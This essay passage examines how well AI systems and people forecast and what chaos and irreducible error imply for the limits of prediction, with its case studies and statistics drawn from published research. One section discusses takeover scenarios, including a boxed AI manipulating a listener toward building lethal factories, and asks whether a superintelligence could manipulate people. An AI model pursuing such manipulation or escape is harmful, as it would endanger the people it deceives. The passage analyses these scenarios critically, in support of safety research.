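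The *Financial Times* ran a test that Good Judgment prefers, comparing an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment reports that the AI system only matched the market and that, according to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the market put the chance of a rate cut in the low 90s and the AI system went below 90% for a time, while the superforecasters stayed at 100%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but it normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, so the test is small, and one correct forecast doesn't show whether 100% was sensible.

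### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Using separate questions avoids selecting bots that happened to get lucky against the professionals. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects including politics, business, health and technology.

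The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 60%, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 59.8%.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers the first five seasons in the table. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the summer result.

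| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies the last interval.)

For the first four seasons the bots showed no clear improvement against the professionals, which surprised Metaculus. They then closed nearly all of the gap in less than a year. The professionals have scored higher in every season, but their lead in the last two was not statistically significant.

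The summer result was not statistically significant, so it doesn't settle which team is better or show that they are equally good. It would be unsurprising if either team were really 5 points better, but it makes a gap of 20 points, like the one in mid-2025, very unlikely. Metaculus also said that people shouldn't confuse its spring result with a tie.

Individual results favour people a little more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Luck plays a larger part in these rankings because they compare so many individuals. Adding weak bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals.

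In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by more. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into this because only 21 questions asked for a continuous number and only nine were multiple choice.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks bots and people on one leaderboard. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that humans took first and second place in the Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI system came third. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still in progress, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares the Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove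 that machines forecast as well as people.

The Cup also shows how much the scaffold matters. In spring, the best of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 33rd out of 1,130. That rank overstates its performance, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the bot was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

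None of these contests compares AI systems with people who refuse to use AI. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals in the Metaculus contests do the same, those contests partly measure how much a skilled person adds to AI, and recent results suggest that isn't much.

### Why tests on old questions mislead

ForecastBench and Metaculus can't score forecasts until the outcomes are known. Testing a system on past questions would be much quicker, but a language model's training data may contain the answers. For example, a model trained on news up to the end of 2025 has been trained on reports that the Federal Reserve cut rates in September of that year. If it is asked to forecast the decision as if it were August, it may give a high probability because of those reports and then write a convincing explanation. Instructing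 it to ignore later events doesn't reliably prevent this.

This is called leakage. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) explains that if the period used for an investment test overlaps with the training data, the model indirectly has information about the future and will look like a much better investor than it is. An earlier study discussed in the paper found that AI models' inflation forecasts became much worse beyond the period covered by their training.

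Leakage can also happen in other ways. A search for news from before an event may return a page that someone edited afterwards. Developers who try many versions of a scaffold on the same old questions and keep the best one have also used the answers, even if the model never saw them. Researchers can reduce leakage, as a team at Tsinghua University did by removing identifying details about Chinese shares so that models couldn't recognise the companies. The *Financial Times* test of rate decisions, which also used past events, controlled for what the model could have learned in training. Researchers can't easily be sure that such controls catch everything, so forecasts made before anyone knows the answer are better evidence.

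### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports an experiment of that kind on business judgment. It used 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps pay for new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training ended. The task was to predict which projects would raise the most money, and the researchers posted the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

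The models and the people all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out how much each project had raised so far. Each of 19 language models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, in case it tended to favour whichever came first. This made 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each had won. They also had 346 managers make three of the same comparisons each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without computers.

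The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and got 67% of pairs right. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, and the weakest investor scored 0.04.

The AI models clearly beat the managers. The comparison with the best investor is less certain because it rests on only 30 projects, and the gap has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so its score probably owes something to luck. Most of the GPT-5 models also did well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71, but their rankings were too similar to count as independent successes. It seems odd that one small model beat a larger version of itself, and that Anthropic's Claude models finished near the bottom of the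 AI systems despite doing well on most other tests.

Csaszar and colleagues compare their result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion. The comparison goes too far, because their contest included no superforecasters, and three investors can't stand in for the best human judges of new ventures. Each manager saw only six projects, so had little chance to develop a consistent view. The outcomes were also only weeks away, whereas an investor wants to know whether a company will still be doing well in five years.

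### How large could the lead be?

In November 2026 Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, at least over short periods, but the evidence that they beat it is weak, and any lead is small. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's margin over the superforecasters is equivalent to about 0.005 on the Brier score. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters beat untrained individuals by 0.11, more than twenty times as much. The comparison is only a rough one because the questions were different. Still, a system that could forecast far better than people should have a much larger lead than Cassi's, unless the questions leave almost no room for one.

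Alexander also believes company founders who report very large profits from AI trading on prediction markets, but a trader can profit from other people's mistakes without being more accurate than a superforecaster. Parity between AI and superforecasters is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people on geopolitics.

For planners, the speed and low cost of AI systems may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. An AI system can forecast hundreds of events for the same plan and redo the forecasts when the news changes.

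A planner also needs to know what would happen if someone took a particular action. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually. The experts were working on an experiment to measure the gap.

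## Does chaos set a limit that no intelligence could pass?

The near-tie between AI systems and superforecasters could mean that both can still improve a lot, or that both are close to the best anyone could do. It is hard to tell which from forecasting contests. For a chaotic system, though, we can calculate a limit on prediction from how fast small errors grow. The weather is chaotic, and parts of the human brain may be too.

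### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting position of some object with a small error, δ. In a chaotic system the error multiplies, on average, by the same factor in each unit of time. After time *t* it has grown to

error = δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the horizon:

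T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy replaces δ with δ/10, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error has to reduce it to a millionth of the tolerable error to double the horizon. Heninger and Johnson describe this as only logarithmic returns from better measurement.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

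Heninger (2023) works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball bounces between three round disks that stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps *L* between the disks are 5 cm.

Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart strike the disk's curved surface at slightly different angles. If they hit it nearly head-on, the angles differ by *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, so their paths then spread apart at an angle of 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which with these measurements is five times the original distance. A glancing hit spreads them further, so five is the minimum.

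An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5¹² is about 244 million). That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The horizon formula gives the same answer, with λ = ln 5 per bounce and Δ = 2 cm:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Horizon in bounces |
|---|---|
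| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Heninger says that quantum mechanics forbids more than atomic precision, so no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. But for an 80-gram ball, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the forecast long before that. Even without this jiggling, measuring ten million times more accurately would add only ten bounces.

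### A millionfold better measurement

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the FLAIRS conference on AI, uses an even simpler system. It squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats this with the result. From 0.5 the sequence goes to −1.65, then 0.82, then −1.22, and it never settles into a pattern. If the number is an object's position in metres and each step takes a second, someone who measures the starting position to within the width of an atom can forecast the position for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to 74 seconds.

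Those 25 extra steps imply that errors grow by about 74% a step on average, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds about four steps. The growth is uneven because each step multiplies a small error by twice the current number, which shrinks the error when the number is close to zero. In the paper, the smallest distance anyone could measure is assumed to be 10⁻³⁵ metres, around the Planck length. Reducing the error to that size makes the horizon only 3.14 times as long as it was with atomic precision. For three bodies moving under each other's gravity, the same improvement extends the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

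These ratios depend on how accurately the forecaster can already measure. Someone who can measure only to the nearest centimetre has a horizon of roughly 16 steps, and a millionfold improvement would extend it to 41. The gain is still 25 steps, but it more than doubles the horizon. Extra accuracy therefore extends the horizon proportionally more where present measurements are poor, and in most practical matters they are far from atomic precision.

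### The practical limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists distinguish two limits on weather forecasting. The practical limit is how far ahead they can forecast with current instruments and models. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead anyone could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements.

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit at about ten days for the regions between the tropics and the poles, up from seven days 30 years earlier. A forecast usually counts as useful until the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the actual ones falls to 0.6. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths have also improved, by over a day per decade. Five-day forecasts in 2016 had smaller errors than two-day forecasts in 1990.

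### Is there a two-week limit?

In the horizon formula, the horizon keeps growing as measurements improve, however slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere has a fixed limit, because small swirls of air change faster than big storms, so small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from the size of a storm to the weather of a whole continent, two days to grow to the size of a storm from half that size, one day for the step before that, and so on. However tiny the original error, it will spoil the continental forecast within 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days. The real figures are different, but the sum shows how there can be a limit that better measurements couldn't extend. Lorenz's limit depends on the small motions having enough energy, and it disappears in a fluid whose energy falls off steeply enough at small sizes.

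The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts came from a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with the European weather centre's best model. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, with small differences between the starting conditions. When the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the weather at the start, it took 10 to 12 days for the ten forecasts to become as different from one another as the weather on randomly chosen days. When the differences were a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. One forecast with the smaller differences, starting on 24 December 2015, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe 15 days later and extreme cold across most of the United States. Northern Europe actually had a severe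 cold spell, and most of the United States had normal temperatures.

The growth of errors closely fitted this equation:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate for large weather systems, and β represents errors from small ones, such as thunderstorms. If β were zero, a tiny error would grow exponentially, as in the horizon formula. Because β is above zero, the error grows at a rate of about β even when ε is close to zero. Cutting the starting error to one part in ten billion gave almost the same curve as the tenfold cut, so the extra precision would add perhaps hours to the forecast.

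The first reductions in starting error extend forecasts the most. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's error would add two days. A tenfold reduction added only three to five days, when it would have added more than six if every halving added two. Smaller weather systems have shorter limits, which are less than three days for systems under 200 km across and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km.

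These results come from models, and the real atmosphere could behave differently. Zhang and colleagues think that models with finer detail would probably show errors growing even faster. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned their method and experiments, prompting the published *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). The two-week limit applies to a single forecast of the weather at a particular moment. Forecasts that average many runs can remain more accurate than historical averages for longer, up to about 23 days by one estimate.

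### What AI weather models add

The strongest challenge to the two-week limit is Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make two forecasts for each day of 2020. They already knew what weather had followed, so they could adjust each forecast's starting conditions until the forecast matched it as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every one of the 732 forecasts. In 61 forecasts with longer adjustments, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

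Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting conditions exist from which a forecast can stay accurate for about a month, so errors in small weather systems may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought. But nobody can find those conditions without knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast, not just errors in the measurements. When they put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from correcting the model's faults.

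Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, which is another reason to doubt that AI models can reveal the intrinsic limit. One of their AI models could run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, whereas a physics simulation run backwards quickly breaks down. The researchers trace both results to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions of the air.

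Their cleanest evidence comes from a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a model trained on everything. Its errors grew at a rate λ about an eighth of the true one, because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking each one. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with the version that moves forward a day at a time, but for only 2.0 days with the hourly version, in which tiny errors also grew much faster. This test is less clean because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times as often, so ordinary mistakes build up.

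So ignoring detail can improve a forecast, at least up to the intrinsic limit. By one pessimistic estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed a forecaster who finds an almost identical day in the past and predicts that the same weather will follow, which isn't how the new models work. Unlike the limit on the pinball, which holds for any method, a limit derived for one method may not apply to another.

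### Heninger and Johnson's argument

Heninger and Johnson apply these ideas to a superintelligence with as much reasoning power, memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow. Its measurements, theories and arithmetic would still contain some error, and the thermal motion of atoms would add more, so its predictions would have a horizon too. Any plan that needs reliable predictions beyond that horizon will fail, however intelligent the planner is.

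This rules out some of the more extravagant stories about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. Somewhere in the chain, the outcome would depend on something chaotic. This objection is convincing if the AI acts only once, at the start. As AI Impacts acknowledges, few people's worries about AI depend on a story like this.

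Heninger and Johnson make more controversial claims about brains. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and they find it plausible that some human abilities depend on this chaos. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, and a computer simulation of somebody's brain would soon stop matching the original.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews mixed evidence on chaos in the nervous system. Single neurons can fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way, but above 15 flashes a second its response is chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is chaotic until the animal smells something familiar, and then becomes regular. Recordings from the whole brain are clearly chaotic during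 epileptic seizures, when uncertainty about the brain's activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, forecasting the activity ten seconds further ahead would take measurements around 30 million times more accurate. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain, and that some of its activity is unpredictable within a second. That seems right, but the claim is about electrical activity, and a manipulator wants to predict behaviour. A woman's colleagues can correctly expect her at work tomorrow even though her neurons may be unpredictable a second from now. Whether atomic noise affects people's choices depends on whether it grows at every level, from molecules to neurons to behaviour, or averages out at one of them. Heninger and Johnson say this question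 is unsolved.

Manipulators also don't need to simulate a brain. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that many people already manipulate others well using rules of thumb about human nature. AI Impacts thinks such rules may be the best anyone can do over periods longer than a second, just as historical averages beat detailed weather models for forecasts more than about ten days ahead. It suggested checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but had not done so. Even if rules of thumb are the best method, an AI could learn better ones than people have.

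A computational analysis by two neuroscientists, described in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), suggests that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities. But another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does, since the useful part can't depend on unpredictable details. If so, chaos in brains is not a major obstacle to building an AI that thinks as well as people do, though it would still prevent anyone from copying a particular person exactly.

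### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that humans can't achieve much either. People have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon in the same chaotic world that any AI would face, so chaos won't necessarily stop something cleverer.

Chaos theory doesn't show how many predictable parts of the world people have yet to find. Defenders can still coherently argue that people succeeded by finding such parts and that few may be left, but they need other evidence. Weather forecasting suggests that some remain. The weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, and forecasts are still several days short of the limit that Zhang and colleagues estimated. AI Impacts itself doubts Barak and Edelman's view that people with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently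 unpredictable.

### Averages can stay predictable

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. For example, we can look up how often it rains in London in June, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next June. Similarly, an insurer can set a sensible price for flood cover without knowing when floods will happen.

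In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably, and others can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they started. Heninger and Johnson think brains may be like this. Averages are also less useful to a planner who gets only one chance. An insurer with a million customers can rely on the average number of floods, but a general who needs one clear morning for a landing next month can't rely on an average.

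### Planning around chaos

The general could look for a plan that works in any weather. Heninger's own example, pinball, shows how much this can help. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper, and keep it away from the disks. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, because the players have to avoid part of the table.

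His critics draw the opposite conclusion. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter objects that it draws a conclusion about players from a proof about a table with no player. The essay's conclusion would be the same if the horizon had been 120 bounces instead of 12. Another commenter quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired. We can infer almost nothing about the highest possible score from the limit on predicting the ball.

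The first commenter gives a more extreme case, in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody could predict even its next step, and the other earns the largest possible reward. The agent should always take the second, and it doesn't need to know anything about the first. Real planners seldom have such an easy choice, and some goals require a particular result from a chaotic process. A farmer depends on rain, for example, but can store water or plant a crop that survives drought, and a better planner will find more options like these. A planner who can keep intervening may also be able to steer a chaotic system instead of avoiding it.

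### Where the FLAIRS paper goes wrong

The FLAIRS paper reasons that the purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it. Since exponential gains in knowledge bring only linear gains in the horizon, a superintelligence would be "only modestly better" at predicting and planning than people. The paper therefore considers it unlikely that such a machine could outsmart and manipulate us. (It also has a separate argument, from a chess experiment, about the value of searching through more moves.)

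The calculation is correct, but the conclusion about planning doesn't follow from it. The horizon measures how far ahead someone can forecast the exact value of one chaotic quantity. The paper treats it as a limit on prediction and planning in general, including plans that don't depend on any such quantity. It also equates being more intelligent with measuring more accurately.

According to the paper, the number in its example will always stay between −2 and 2, and better measurement does almost nothing to narrow this range. A little algebra does narrow it. A square is never negative, so subtracting 1.9 from one can't give a number below −1.9. From a start of 0.5, the number also never gets further than 1.9 from zero, so it can't go above 1.9² − 1.9 = 1.71. Someone who works this out knows more about the millionth step without measuring the start any better.

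A planner that predicts only modestly better than humans could still do harm. According to the paper, a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. Even if chaos keeps every trader's forecasts short, the one who can predict furthest ahead would still profit most.

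## How much of social and political life could be predicted at all?

Heninger could calculate a limit on predicting pinball from the size of the disks and the gaps between them. Nobody has equations like that for an election or a child's progress at school. Researchers instead look at how well people and computer models have predicted such things and try to work out how much of the remaining error anyone could have avoided.

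### How information changes the limit

Suppose a forecaster is watching 100 border disputes. Given everything the forecaster knows, each has a 30% chance of turning violent this year. The best forecast for each is 0.3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, where lower is better. All of this is irreducible error, meaning that the forecaster can't reduce it without more information.

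Then the forecaster gets satellite photographs. In half of the disputes, the photographs show no troops near the border, and the chance of violence is 10%. In the other half, they show troops gathering, and the chance is 50%. The best expected scores are now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. The disputes are the same, but the irreducible error is lower because the forecaster knows more.

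The improvement equals the variance of the new chances:

new irreducible error = old irreducible error − variance of the new chances

Here both chances are 0.2 away from the original 0.3, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Photographs that left every dispute at 30% would be useless. If they moved every chance to 0% or 100%, no irreducible error would remain.

A forecaster can also waste good information. Someone who has the photographs but says 30% and 70%, instead of 10% and 50%, is 0.2 too high each time. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the score and brings it back to 0.21, as if the photographs didn't exist. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call this second part learning error:

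expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among cases that look identical to the forecaster. Learning error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the true average outcome for those cases. Researchers can't tell from a poor score alone how much of the error is of each kind. They would need many cases that look identical to measure irreducible error directly, and these are rare in politics.

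### 160 teams and 4,242 families

In 2017 a group of researchers held a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how accurately anyone could predict the course of people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, and visited the families' homes. By the time the children were nine, there were 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

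The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or had faced material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

The organisers scored the entries by R², the proportion by which a model's squared error is smaller than the squared error from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. (Perfect use of the satellite photographs would give an R² of 0.04/0.21, or 0.19.) Because R² is based on squared error, even a score of 0.2 means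 that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from always predicting the average.

A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a similar one, measured when the child was nine.

Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining the entries helped very little. All the teams did badly on the same cases, such as children with unusually high or low grades and families who lost their homes.

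So many teams took part that the result is unlikely to come from one team's mistakes or one technique. But every team had the same data, which may have lacked something important. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information, for example, to protect the families' privacy. Salganik and colleagues say that their result applies directly to only one setting. It is good evidence of how much researchers could predict from that survey with the methods of 2017. It doesn't show how well an observer could predict with other information or a much better understanding of families.

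### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They chose many of these families because the child's grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know the predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

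Some of the causes of the children's outcomes came after the survey data ended. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. For a boy called Charles, the model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him work upstairs again, and his grades recovered.

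The survey missed other, earlier causes or recorded them too crudely. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the 3.04 the model had predicted. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Hennessey's average was 1.25, and the model had predicted 2.71. She had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

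These explanations are plausible, but bad grades are easy to explain afterwards, and some children do well despite losing a parent. The interviews can't show how much better the predictions would have been if the model had been given these facts about every family. The researchers also found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have helped much.

The models had trouble learning from the data they did have. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a model that included only the effect of each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Collecting data on more families would reduce this learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions would lower the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the model would have more to learn from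 the same number of children.

Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how much of the total error is irreducible, which we'd need to know to judge how well a superintelligence would do with the same survey. If most of the error is learning error, a system that understood families much better could predict far more accurately from the same answers. If most of it is irreducible, the system would need new information. Some of that would be easy to get, since anyone in touch with Bella's family would have known that her father had died. The Challenge tested predictions based on information up to age nine, and an observer who kept watching would face less irreducible error each year.

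### Predicting retweets

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) had far more cases to work with in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, which used 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link, using only what was known before it began to spread. They trained their models on the first three weeks of data and tested them on the final week.

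| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's website, subject and past success | under 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the person posting it, such as number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| These facts plus the person's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

A Twitter user's past success, measured by average retweets on their last 200 tweets, predicted how widely a new tweet would spread almost as well as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining error comes from chance. They may be right, but their other measures were crude. The model included a link's general topic, for instance, but had no measure of whether a joke was funny. The researchers accept that better measures or models could still emerge.

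They also point to an earlier Twitter study, in which a model's average predictions matched the actual averages almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), but its predictions for individual tweets were much less accurate (R² of 0.34). Averages can therefore be useful even when individual cases are hard to predict. A company that posts thousands of links could plan around the average without knowing which link would go viral. The result doesn't prove that the individual errors were due to chance, however, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still lack useful information.

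Martin and colleagues then simulated a network of 7 million people to see how well a forecaster could do with perfect knowledge. Anyone who shared an item had a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbour, and the researchers ran 8 billion of these cascades. If all items were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew how contagious they were and who would share each one first could reach an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between items, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact value for each item. This is probably because the more contagious items sometimes spread very widely, and the size of these large cascades varies a lot.

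Small mistakes also made forecasts less accurate. In one version where all items were equally contagious, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the forecaster's error about contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

However, even with "perfect knowledge" in the simulation, which neighbours share an item is a matter of chance. Among real people, it depends partly on who is online and what they like, which an observer could sometimes find out. So the simulation's limit applies to someone who knows an item's general appeal but little about each user.

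Predictions also improve greatly once a link has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues excluded such predictions because they wanted to know whether someone could design a success in advance. A planner who can wait for early results could use them.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Music Lab, an online experiment, is probably the closest anyone has come to rerunning history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

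The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads, and participants saw only how many times each song had been downloaded in their own world. In the first of two experiments the songs appeared in a random order, and in the second the most downloaded songs came first.

The songs' success varied more between these worlds than between groups of independent listeners, who chose without seeing the download counts. It varied most when the most popular songs were listed first. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly in any world, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

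All eight worlds had the same songs and very similar audiences, but the songs' popularity varied between them. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the audience's general tastes still couldn't have said which middling song would become a hit in a particular world. This is stronger evidence of a limit than the Fragile Families result, because the researchers kept the songs and the kind of audience the same.

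Salganik, Dodds and Watts go too far when they conclude that the predictability of success has inherent limits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds in their experiment contained different people, who arrived in a different order, so someone who knew who would arrive next and what they liked could have made better predictions. Nobody is likely to have that information, but a forecaster could also improve predictions by looking at the first few hundred downloads.

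The size of the effect may also depend on the design of the website. MIT News reports that Coco Krumme, Alex Pentland and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found a measure of song quality that was consistent across all the worlds. They suggest that the way the original researchers organised the sites may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does.

People may be able to manipulate an outcome that observers can't predict. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity rankings so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Someone who controlled the download counts could therefore influence which songs succeeded without being able to predict what would have happened otherwise.

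### Are trained forecasters already near the limit?

Narayanan, who co-wrote the Fragile Families paper with many others, makes a broader claim with Kapoor in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think some areas, including forecasting and persuasion, have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

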